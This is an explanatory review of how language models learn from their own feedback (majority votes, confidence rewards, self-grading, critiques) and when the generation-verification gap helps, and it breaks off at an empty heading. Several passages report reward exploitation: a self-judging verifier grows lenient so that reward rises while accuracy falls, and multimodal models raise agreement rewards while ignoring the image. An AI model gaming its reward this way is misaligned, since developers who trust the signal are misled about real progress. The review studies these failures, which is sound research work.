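# Why self-generated feedback improves AI models in some domains and modalities but not others

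## How a model learns from or revises with its own feedback

Self-generated feedback is any signal a model produces about the quality of its own output, such as a vote among several of its answers, the probability it gave to its own words, a grade, or a written critique. Developers use these signals to revise a single output or to train the model further. This feedback is appealing because human labels are expensive and the hardest problems may have no answer key.

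Training a model on its own feedback raises accuracy in some settings and lowers it in others. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching its own most frequent answer, without using any labels. This raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%, but the same method lowered its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 29.1% to 27.7%. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own grades for following instructions, without safeguards, and its accuracy on the benchmark IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

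Work in this area builds on three papers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on its own chains of reasoning, keeping only those that ended in the known correct answer. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model draft, criticise and rewrite its own text without changing its weights. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had a model score its own answers out of five, then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

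### The loop

The loop usually begins with several attempts at the same task. A language model writes by drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, so repeated runs on one prompt give different answers. Yuan and colleagues drew four answers per prompt, Zuo and colleagues drew 64, and Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew 128 in *Mind the Gap*. The attempts have to differ in quality so that the loop can select better ones, which would be impossible if the model always returned its most likely continuation.

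The model that produces the attempts is the generator, and whatever judges them is the verifier. Verifier strength is how well the verifier separates good outputs from bad ones, measured against the truth. When feedback is self-generated, one model plays both roles, and its judgement can come from four sources.

Agreement is the crudest of them. A short program extracts the final answer from each attempt, finds the most frequent one, and gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches it and 0 to the rest. This works when the answer is a number but not when it is an essay, because no two essays will match. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that many general tasks lack any usable rule for voting. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways voting can go wrong even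 where it is possible: the model's most probable answer may be wrong, or the sample may be too small to reveal which answer is most probable. Drawing more samples corrects only the second error.

A confidence reward can be computed from a single attempt. The training code rewards text when the model assigned high probabilities to the tokens it generated, or when its probability distribution over possible tokens was sharply peaked. He et al. call agreement and confidence rewards "intrinsic" because both are computed entirely from the model's own samples and probabilities.

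To get a grade, the developer prompts the model to act as a judge. Song and colleagues tried using the probability the model assigns to the word "Correct", a score from 1 to 10 with a justification, and a knockout tournament between pairs of answers. Dash and colleagues broke each instruction into a checklist, asked for a yes or no on every item, and based the reward on the share of items met. If an instruction asked for three bullet points, a mention of Paris, and no use of a certain word, a reply that met only the first two requirements would earn two thirds of the reward.

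A written critique can say what is wrong and how to fix it, which a numerical score cannot. In one example from Madaan and colleagues, a model wrote a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, then gave the feedback that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would do the same job.

The model can then use its judgement for revision or training. In revision, the draft and the critique go back into the prompt and the model writes a new draft. Madaan and colleagues allowed up to four such rounds. The weights don't change, so any improvement is limited to that output. In training, the judgement is used to update the weights, which changes every later answer and every later judgement, since the same weights produce both. Training can therefore go wrong in ways that revision cannot.

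Then the process repeats. *AdaSTaR* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of training loop. Some methods collect new data with the latest model but always retrain from the original one, while others continue training the latest model. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original to avoid overfitting. Yuan and colleagues trained each model from its predecessor, hoping that a better model would also be a better judge.

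### Three ways of changing the weights

Fine-tuning on selected samples is the most direct method. The developer keeps the attempts that passed the verifier and trains the model to reproduce them. STaR is the standard example. Zelikman and colleagues prompted GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, with a few worked examples and had it generate reasoning for thousands of questions. They fine-tuned it on the reasoning that reached the correct answer, then repeated the process until performance levelled off.

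With this recipe, the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. The remedy was to put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, ask for reasoning that leads to it, and then remove the hint before training, as if the model had reasoned without it. Models trained this way scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times the size. On adding numbers of up to five digits, they scored 89.5% after 16 rounds, against 76.3% for a model trained on sums without written reasoning. However, the filter checks only the final answer, so on a question with five options, a blind guess passes one time in five and the reasoning that came with it is added to the training set.

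Preference training also uses the failures. Each training example is a prompt with a better answer and a worse one. Yuan and colleagues took the highest- and lowest-scoring of the four candidates and dropped the pair if the scores were equal. The usual method is DPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). For each answer, DPO divides the probability under the model being trained by the probability under a fixed reference copy, normally the starting model. Training raises this ratio for the better answer relative to the worse one. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order count for more, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it relies on the "better" and "worse" labels being right, and in a self-rewarding loop those labels come from the model itself.

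Reinforcement learning uses the reward directly. The model samples answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In GRPO, the algorithm that Zuo and colleagues used, the update depends on how far each answer's reward is above or below the average for the same prompt. With majority-vote rewards, the model therefore learns nothing from a question on which all its samples agree, because every reward equals the average.

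Most versions add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one. Rafailov and colleagues explain that a learned reward is accurate only on outputs like those it was built on, and that without the penalty the model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The optimal solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the total to 1. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a question end in "12", and this majority answer gets reward 1 while the others get 0. The share of "12" then rises to 64% at β = 1, and to 83% at β = 0.5, where the penalty is weaker, whether or not 12 is correct. Repeated rounds raise the share further. This shift of probability onto outputs the model already favoured is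 called sharpening.

The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward, but the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) concludes that the penalty alone does not stop a model from exploiting flaws in the reward.

Song and colleagues treat fine-tuning on selected samples and penalised reinforcement learning as one operation, in which the verifier's score determines each answer's weight. The weights are 0 or 1 under selection and vary smoothly with the score under reinforcement learning. Training must then make the model reproduce the reweighted distribution accurately. A fine-tuned model can score higher merely because it has learned to put its answers in the format the benchmark requires, so Song and colleagues prefer to measure the gain from reweighting directly, before any training.

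### What counts as self-generated

Pan and colleagues define self-reward strictly, as feedback a model gets from itself without additional rules or external models. Few systems meet this definition. Yuan and colleagues, for example, first taught their model to judge using 1,630 example evaluations, selected because their rankings agreed with human rankings, and people wrote the scoring guide. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts such methods by what filters the outputs, and includes Constitutional AI, which filters them by adherence to a set of safety principles. A grade can sensibly be called self-generated when the model makes the judgement, even if people supplied the standard.

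A separate critic model falls outside the definition, however similar its training. A frozen copy of the generator is harder to classify, because it begins as the same model but training changes only the generator. Dash and colleagues explain that a generator can raise its reward against a fixed verifier only by producing outputs the verifier already scores highly. When the two share weights, the reward can also rise because the verifier becomes more lenient. In their failed run, the measured reward improved while accuracy on the task declined. Freezing the verifier prevents it from becoming more lenient, but also preserves any blind spots the model had at the start of training.

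Some training loops use a reference answer that the model will not have after training. In STaR, the model writes its own reasoning, but an answer key determines which reasoning is kept. The feedback is therefore an external check, meaning a test whose result does not come from the model's judgement. Self-distillation, a newer technique, makes the distinction between self-generated and external feedback even less clear, because the model produces the training signal using outside information. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes how one copy of the model sees extra information, such as a reference solution, and a second copy without it learns to match the first copy's probabilities token by token.

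Running a program is also an external check. He and colleagues class compilers and proof checkers as external rewards because their results stay equally reliable as the model improves. But a program tests only what somebody wrote into it. If the model also writes the tests, they may repeat the misunderstanding in the code, even though execution is exact. Chen and colleagues describe model-written tests as noisy and prone to fit the incorrect code they came with. Some designs combine external checks with the model's own feedback. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a tool-based check to the majority vote to keep a popular wrong answer from automatically being rewarded and becoming more common each round.

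### Three explanations and what they predict

One explanation for the uneven record is that a loop improves a model only as far as its verifier can tell good outputs from bad. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers, then program execution, then learned judges, and finally the model's own confidence and consistency. They observe that demonstrated improvement follows this order, though they call it a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. If this explanation is right, gains should grow when the verifier gets better and the generator stays the same, and an external check should rescue a loop that fails when the model judges itself. Verifier strength has to be measured for each task, not just inferred from the type of signal, because the jump from 12.9% to 40.2% came from majority voting, which relies on the model's own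 consistency, one of the lowest-ranked signals.

Another candidate is the generation-verification gap, the gain in average quality from using a verifier's scores to reweight or filter a generator's outputs. On this view, self-generated feedback helps to the extent that a model is better at checking answers than producing them. Testing a proposed integral takes only a few numerical evaluations and is much easier than finding one, but confirming an obscure date relies on the same memory as recalling it. Gains should therefore appear in tasks like the first and vanish in tasks like the second, and with a fixed verifier they should shrink as the generator improves. As predicted, Song and colleagues found that most models gained nothing on information retrieval and that a given verifier added less to stronger generators.

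Explaining a model's improvement by this gap risks circularity, because the gap is itself a gain in performance. It explains something only if we can measure it before training or infer it from the task, and inferring it from the task is risky. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model with four billion parameters taught itself to do better on logic puzzles with two or three characters, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth, but it could not supply the signal needed to progress to puzzles with six to eight. In theory, the advantage of checking over solving grows with the number of characters, because eight characters allow 256 combinations of liars and truth-tellers, while testing one combination still takes a single pass through the statements. Either this model could not check solutions reliably, or it produced too few correct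 ones for checking to help.

The remaining explanation, perceptual grounding, applies to images and video. It is how much a judgement depends on the picture rather than on what the accompanying text makes likely. A model asked the colour of a banana can answer "yellow" every time without using the image, and a majority vote will reward that answer even when the banana in the photograph is green. Chen and colleagues cite work on self-training in which multimodal models could optimise rewards for agreement while neglecting the visual input. They report a similar shortcut in self-distillation, where the copy of the model that sees the reference text can guide the other copy without using the image.

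This claim can be tested by blanking out the image or swapping it for another and checking whether the verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same, training should raise agreement and leave accuracy flat or falling. But an ungrounded verifier may just be a weak verifier. Grounding is a separate explanation only if a model that judges text well still judges images badly, and if making its verdicts depend on the image fixes the feedback loop even when its judgement of text gets no better.

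## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

Song and colleagues give the generation-verification gap a precise form. Let J(f) stand for the average quality of a model f's answers on some task. On a mathematics test, where a right answer counts 1 and a wrong one 0, J(f) is the model's accuracy. The gap is the difference that a verifier g makes:

gap(f, g) = J(f after reweighting by g's scores) − J(f)

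When a model judges its own answers, f and g are the same model.

The gap is hard to compare between models, because a generator already right 99% of the time cannot gain more than one percentage point. The relative gap accounts for this by dividing the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score, then averaging over questions. Going from 60% to 80% and going from 90% to 95% both count as a relative gap of 50%, because each covers half the remaining distance.

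Training helps when the answers vary in quality, the verifier's scores provide information about that quality, and the update closely reproduces the reweighted answers. Accuracy then rises by at least the gap minus any error in the update.

### A worked example

Suppose a generator produces 100 answers, 60 of them right, and its verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The verifier then accepts 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so 77% of the 70 accepted answers are right, a gap of 17 points over the generator's 60%.

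Now suppose the verifier also accepts 90% of the wrong answers. It then passes 54 right and 36 wrong answers, so accuracy stays at 60%. A verifier that accepts 50% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones lowers accuracy to 48%, because it passes 30 right answers and 32 wrong ones.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 77% |
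| 90% | 90% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.63 | 48% |
| 5% | 1% | 5 | 88% |

Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of two acceptance rates, the rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones. An accuracy of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by a ratio of 2.25 gives odds of about 3.4 to 1, which is an accuracy of 77%.

A verifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will help. The strict verifier in the bottom row rejects 95% of right answers, and only 43% of its verdicts are correct, but it raises answer accuracy to 88%. The verifier that accepts nine answers in ten regardless of quality is correct 58% of the time but doesn't improve answer accuracy at all. With the strict verifier, the developer has to sample about 30 answers for every one it accepts.

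The gain also depends on the generator's initial accuracy. With a ratio of 2.25, a generator that is right 5% of the time rises to 11%, and one that is right 95% of the time rises to 98%. The relative gap is 6% for the weak generator and 54% for the strong one, although the verifier separates right from wrong equally well in both cases. If the relative gap grows with model size, this may therefore partly reflect larger models' higher initial accuracy rather than better verification.

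### Gains on mathematics

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions were 1,320 school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K and 5,000 competition problems from MATH. Each model answered every question 128 times and judged each of its answers once.

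The smallest models gained little or nothing. Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters solved 11% of the GSM8K problems, but its gap was close to zero or negative under nearly every verification method. Larger models gained more in relative terms. When they scored answers from 1 to 10 and kept those with at least an 8, the relative gap in the Qwen-1.5 family rose from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 15% at 72 billion, with a dip at 7 billion. In the Llama-2 family, it rose from 0.4% at 7 billion parameters to 12% at 70 billion. The researchers conjecture that the relative gap grows linearly with the logarithm of pre-training computation.

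The absolute gap showed no such trend, at 2.1 points for the Qwen-1.5 model with 4 billion parameters and 2.5 points for the one with 72 billion. Still, larger models seem to be somewhat better judges. With yes-or-no verdicts, filtering multiplied the overall odds of a right answer by about 1.07 for the model with 1.8 billion parameters and about 1.22 for the largest. These are rough estimates from the overall accuracies. The effect is far smaller than in the worked example, partly because filtering changes nothing on questions a model always gets right or always gets wrong.

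Results depended heavily on how the models were asked for a verdict. Keeping only the 20% of answers with the highest probability of "Correct" lowered the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model by 5.6 points. When the models wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, all the medium and large ones had a positive gap. Even then, they rated their own answers leniently, most often giving 10 out of 10.

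The trend with model size is also less reliable in the models that people use. It disappeared in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. It held in the chat versions of Llama-2, but that family had only three models. Song and colleagues point out that some newer models went through a round of self-improvement before release, so it's unclear how much more they can gain.

To separate the two roles, they also paired different models within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, using one to generate answers and another to check them. For a given generator, the gap grew as the verifier got larger. It shrank with stronger generators because their mistakes are harder to spot. A small model checking a larger one did not reliably help.

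A verifier's usefulness depends on its relation to the model that produced the answer, as well as on its size. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared models checking their own solutions, those of models in the same family, and those of models in other families. Self-verification brought little gain on any task, and verification across families often brought more. Models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and further training in reasoning could strengthen this bias. A model that accepted a flawed step when solving a problem is likely to accept it again when checking the solution.

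### Repeated rounds

Song and colleagues then ran the whole loop several times on GSM8K, with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for all model sizes. On MATH it took four rounds. When the score was the probability of the word "Correct", the 7-billion-parameter model had almost nothing left to gain after one round.

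The researchers attribute some of the improvement to formatting rather than judgement. After the first round, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were more accurate than their starting accuracy and gap could explain. Before training, strict and lenient marking of the answer format gave different scores, but after one round the scores agreed.

The loop also made the answers less varied. The researchers tracked pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. It rose from round to round for small k but fell for large k. Suppose a model gets a hard problem right in 3% of its attempts. A hundred attempts will include a right answer 95% of the time. If the verifier fails to recognise the rare right answer and training cuts the model's success rate to 0.5%, a hundred attempts will include a right answer only 39% of the time. The model's single-attempt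 accuracy on that problem has barely changed, and its average accuracy across all problems may well have risen because of gains on easier ones.

Large-k performance no longer fell when the researchers selected answers using the true labels instead of the model's verdicts. It still fell when they used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model to judge the 7-billion-parameter one. This suggests that the loss comes from wrong answers the verifier accepts, and that a stronger but imperfect verifier does not prevent it.

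### Puzzles that are easy to check in principle

Sudoku should be an ideal case if the difficulty of the task alone determined the gap. Checking a finished grid only requires confirming that no number repeats in any row, column or box and that the given numbers are unchanged. Finding the solution requires search, and no known method stays fast as the grid grows.

Song and colleagues tested models on 288 puzzles, each a 4×4 grid with a single solution. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised this by 17 points, to about 26%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters rose from 1.7% to about 7%, but the Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of the same size both got slightly worse, so size did not guarantee improvement.

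Most of the models that failed here had improved on school mathematics, where the theoretical advantage of checking is smaller. The researchers suggest that models see plenty of checked mathematics during pre-training and hardly any checked sudoku, but they admit that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. The experiment at least shows that a checking procedure that takes little computation does not help a model that cannot carry it out reliably.

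More recent models can, to some extent, check their own work on much harder mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models reviewed their own solutions to open-ended problems step by step. They consistently agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than they had got right. This is a fairly low bar, because a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators exactly as often as its steps were right. The comparison also does not measure how much accuracy a developer would gain by filtering with these verdicts.

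### Facts a model recognises but cannot recall

Song and colleagues found almost no gap in factual recall, which they tested on 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. The Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41% of them correctly. No model in any family gained as much as one point from filtering, and several lost one or two.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that checking a fact is easier for models than stating it, at least for a while. They invented 150 facts (for example, that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari) and wrote ten differently worded sentences about each. They trained eight models on these sentences, two each from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After every pass through the data, they asked each model to state each fact, to confirm it, and to reject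 a false version. None of these questions appeared in the training data.

In all eight models, verification improved before generation. For part of training, a model could recognize Hoibalbali as the right cure but could not name it when asked. The gap usually closed with more training, though never fully in the smaller Phi model. The training loss, which developers use to track progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

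When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and levelled off much higher, especially in larger models and in models that had trained on the facts for longer.

In a third experiment, the researchers rewrote every sentence with a new answer and continued training. When asked to produce an answer, the models gave the new one, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The training data included no statement that the old answer was now false. Such a model would evaluate its own answers about changing facts poorly, because it would reward an outdated answer as readily as a current one.

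The same pattern appears in large commercial models. Davidson and colleagues asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families about stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 could give the correct score half the time. It accepted the true score 80% of the time and a false one 12% of the time, a ratio of almost 7. On music charts, the models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position a week earlier or later.

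More reasoning did not help much. Averaged over the three datasets, raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium increased the share of true statements it accepted from 82% to 90%, and the share of false statements it accepted from 36% to 39%. The ratio of the two rates stayed at about 2.3, so the model accepted more statements of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart.

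Subtracting recall from verification accuracy can also mislead, since guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, recalled almost none of the facts and gave the right verdict 39% of the time. That counts as a gap of 39 points, even though the model did worse than guessing. The researchers therefore also use a corrected measure, which subtracts the score a verifier would get by always giving the more likely verdict.

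### Reconciling the two findings on facts

Davidson and colleagues explain the earlier result by how often a model has seen a fact. A model that has hardly seen a fact can neither state nor verify it, and one that has seen it many times can do both, so verifying is easier than stating only at intermediate levels of exposure. On this account, the models have seen most of the facts in Natural Questions often enough that verifying them is no longer easier than stating them.

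This can only be part of the explanation, because even the best Qwen-2 model got more than half of the questions wrong. Its errors would have to come mainly from facts it had seen too rarely even to recognise, and neither team measured whether they did.

Another difference, which may matter more, is that researchers supplied the false candidates in the experiments with invented facts and basketball scores, while the model produces them in a self-improvement loop. When a model gives a wrong date, it is usually the date the model rates as most likely, so the model is unlikely to reject it when checking the answer. A random wrong date is easier to reject. Davidson and colleagues distinguish these two situations, but they did not test how well a model selects among its own answers.

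Song and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because for Natural Questions they reported only results based on the probability of the word "Correct", a method that had been less stable on mathematics. A model that reasoned before judging an answer might do better. For now, their results are still the more direct evidence on self-generated feedback, and they suggest that a model can recognise facts it cannot recall and still gain nothing from checking its own answers.

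### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Part of the confusion comes from using one name for different kinds of gap, of which Davidson and colleagues distinguish three. A factual gap is the difference between recalling something and recognising it, which psychologists have long studied in people. Researchers can measure it objectively and trace it to particular sentences in the training data. A computational gap arises when finding a solution takes search but checking one does not, as in sudoku. Its results are also easy to measure, but the skill behind them draws on many scattered training examples.

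An aesthetic gap is the difference between being able to appreciate good work and being able to produce it when success has no objective measure. Many people can recognise great prose without being able to write it, and language models sometimes rate a stronger model's text above their own.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that the gap between checking and producing is especially large in creative work, because a piece has to be both good and different from what already exists, which makes the search harder. It also cautions that the verifier only estimates quality in creative work, so choosing the highest-scoring piece raises the expected quality but guarantees nothing. The argument assumes that models can judge good writing easily, without measuring this.

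### When models produce what they cannot judge

Sometimes checking an answer seems to be harder than producing it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. Each task was given in two forms, one that required writing a response and one that required choosing the right response from several. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing but worse than people at choosing.

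The models did worst when the wrong options were subtle. On a news summarisation task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were about something else. With carefully made alternatives, its accuracy fell to 19%, while people remained accurate. The researchers also questioned models about text the models had written. GPT-4 once wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

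The claim holds when a model is worse at judging than a person who writes equally well. Such a model can still judge well enough to improve its own answers, so these results do not rule out a positive gap. They do show that a model's judgments are least reliable when the errors are subtle, as a strong generator's errors tend to be.

Producing an answer can also be easier than judging one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that generation gets easier as the share of acceptable answers grows. If one in ten possible outputs were acceptable, random guessing would succeed after ten tries on average. A judge, however, must decide whatever borderline cases it receives. For example, a news article has thousands of good one-sentence summaries, and a writer needs only one of them, but a judge may have to notice that a summary has a single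 detail wrong. When the boundary between right and wrong answers is clear, as with odd and even numbers, checking stays easy no matter how many right answers there are.

The same work shows that choosing from a list is easier than verifying a single answer, because the list always contains a correct one. GPT-4 scored 19% on the hard summaries, so it is probably also poor at verifying summaries one at a time.

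*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Kim et al., 2024) tested how accurately models grade answers with a single verdict, using 905 trivia questions. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly, but when it graded three other models' answers, only 80% of its grades were right on average. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 79% and 62%. Most of the shortfall came from grading Vicuna-13b, a much weaker model. PaLM-2 was the exception, scoring 66% on answering and 70% on grading. The models also misjudged their own work. GPT-4 did not mark about 8% of its own right answers as correct, and GPT-3.5 did not mark about 18% of its own as correct.

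PaLM-2's apparent success shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of a verifier. On questions that PaLM-2 had answered correctly, it accepted 91% of other models' right answers but also 84% of their wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.1. GPT-4 accepted 79% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a ratio of 3.8. PaLM-2 approved nearly everything, so it scored well because most of the answers were right, but it would have been almost useless for filtering out the wrong ones.

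A model that judges single answers well may still be bad at writing the standard used to judge other answers. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 models lists of words and a simple rule, such as that a word must contain a double letter. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed words and wrongly included ones. The smallest model scored 0.60 and the largest 0.77 when judging one word at a time, but they scored only 0.26 and 0.48 when they had to write out all the matching words at once.

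The models interpreted the rule correctly, since the short programs that the researchers asked them to write to apply it scored about 0.99. Letting a model reason first also closed the gap on these lists. But many tasks have no rule that a short program can express. On those tasks, the model-written standards failed mostly by leaving out correct answers. Such omissions are hard to catch because a reviewer sees only what is on the list. In one training experiment, accuracy was 1.9 points lower with rewards based on a model-written answer key than with rewards based on a complete key, and it was lower in all six pairs of runs.

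### Combining several weak verifiers

Several weak verifiers may be strong when combined. The verifier in the worked example accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy from 60% to 77%. Suppose the developer adds a second verifier with the same rates that makes its mistakes independently. Keeping only the answers both accept raises accuracy to 88%, because each verifier multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.25 (90% divided by 40%). If the second verifier always made the same mistakes as the first, adding it would not improve accuracy.

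Song and colleagues tried this with a single model, keeping only answers that passed three different forms of self-verification. For the Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gap rose from 5.3 points with the best single method to 7.6 points. For the model with 72 billion parameters, it rose from 2.5 to 3.7. Combining the methods helped because verdicts from different prompts were only loosely related.

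*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combines 33 different models in a system called Weaver. The paper uses "generation-verification gap" in a different sense, to mean the difference between pass@k and the accuracy of the answers the verifier selects. A large gap in this sense means the verifier is missing right answers that the generator produced, so a smaller gap is better.

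Averaging the verifiers' scores worked badly because the poor verifiers made the combined score less accurate. Weaver therefore weights each verifier by its reliability, which it estimates from how often pairs of verifiers agree, without needing a large set of known answers. If the verifiers' mistakes are independent, two good verifiers will agree more often than two bad ones, and Weaver can use the agreement rates across all pairs to estimate how often each verifier accepts right and wrong answers. The developer needs true answers for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate what share of the generator's answers is right.

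The researchers had Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters answer each question 100 times, on one mathematics benchmark and three tests of science and general knowledge. The first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average, and majority voting reached 72.2%. Weaver reached 87.7%, close to the 91.9% that a perfect verifier would have reached. A method that had the model check its own answers scored within one percentage point of the first answer on all four tests.

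Weaver's feedback comes mostly from other models, so it is not self-generated. Weaver's success suggests that the generator had produced many correct answers and was limited mainly by its ability to pick them out.

Adding more verifiers brought smaller and smaller gains, because many of them were wrong about the same hard questions. Weaver also did poorly on the most difficult competition problems, where very few of the sampled answers were right. If only 1% of the answers to a problem are right, and a verifier is 20 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, about five out of six of the answers it accepts will still be wrong.

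## Rewards from agreement and confidence in mathematics

Mathematics is well suited to testing agreement and confidence rewards because the answer to most problems is a number or short expression that a program can compare. These rewards have tripled some math scores and reduced others to zero.

### Majority-vote rewards

A majority-vote reward is 1 for each attempt that ends in the most frequent answer and 0 for the rest. Zuo and colleagues call their version test-time reinforcement learning because they train on the test questions, without the answers. They take the majority vote over 64 samples per question and train the model on 32 of them. They train and test each model separately on each benchmark.

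| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains on GPQA are much smaller than those on mathematics. This may be partly because GPQA questions offer four options, so wrong answers are less scattered and can more easily outvote the right one. The method also requires a model that finds right answers fairly often. Mistral-Nemo, which solved 0.8% of AIME problems before training, solved none afterwards, although it gained ten points on the easier MATH-500.

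When the most common answer is wrong, most of the rewards can still be right, which limits the damage. Suppose the right answer is 12, and a model's ten attempts give 15 three times, 12 once, and six other numbers once each. Because 15 is the most common answer, the three attempts that gave it are wrongly rewarded, and the correct attempt gets 0. The other six attempts are wrong and also get 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

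In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) independently developed nearly the same method, which they called self-rewarded training (SRT). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three large problem sets and tested it on other competitions, which shows whether the improvement carries over to new problems and what happens when training runs longer.

### Confidence rewards

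Confidence rewards use the probabilities the model assigned to tokens while writing, rather than its final answer. In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in the text, π_t is the model's probability distribution for the token at position t, y_t is the token it wrote there, and U is the distribution in which every token is equally likely.

| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
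| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ π_t) | distributions far from uniform |
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(π_t) | little uncertainty at each position |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ log π_t(y_t) | likely tokens, on average |
| Sequence probability | π₁(y₁) × π₂(y₂) × … × π_T(y_T) | a likely text as a whole |

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and H is the entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token. These rewards don't require comparing final answers, so developers can also apply them to programs and other text.

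Sequence probability and average log-probability favour different texts. If every token has probability 0.9, a ten-token text has a sequence probability of 0.35 and a twenty-token text has 0.12, so the shorter text gets almost three times the reward. The average log-probability is the same for both, but a model can raise it by adding predictable text. If the model follows the twenty tokens with eighty repetitive ones, each with probability 0.99, the geometric mean probability per token rises from 0.90 to 0.97.

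### How one update changes the majority answer's share

Under the penalised objective described earlier, a full update multiplies the majority answer's share p by e^(1/β), leaves the other shares as they are, and then rescales. The total before rescaling is p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p, so the majority answer's new share is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. Suppose a wrong answer has 40% of the samples, the right answer has 35%, and β = 1.

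| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The correct answer started five points behind the wrong one. If it had started five points ahead, the same three updates would have raised accuracy from 40% to 93% rather than reducing it to close to zero.

The majority answer's share keeps growing only because each update starts from the result of the previous one. If the penalty always measured distance from the original model, the share would stop at 64%. In practice, this limit is weak because developers use a very small β. With β = 0.005, a value He and colleagues tried, one full update would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^200.

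### The convergence theorem and its proof

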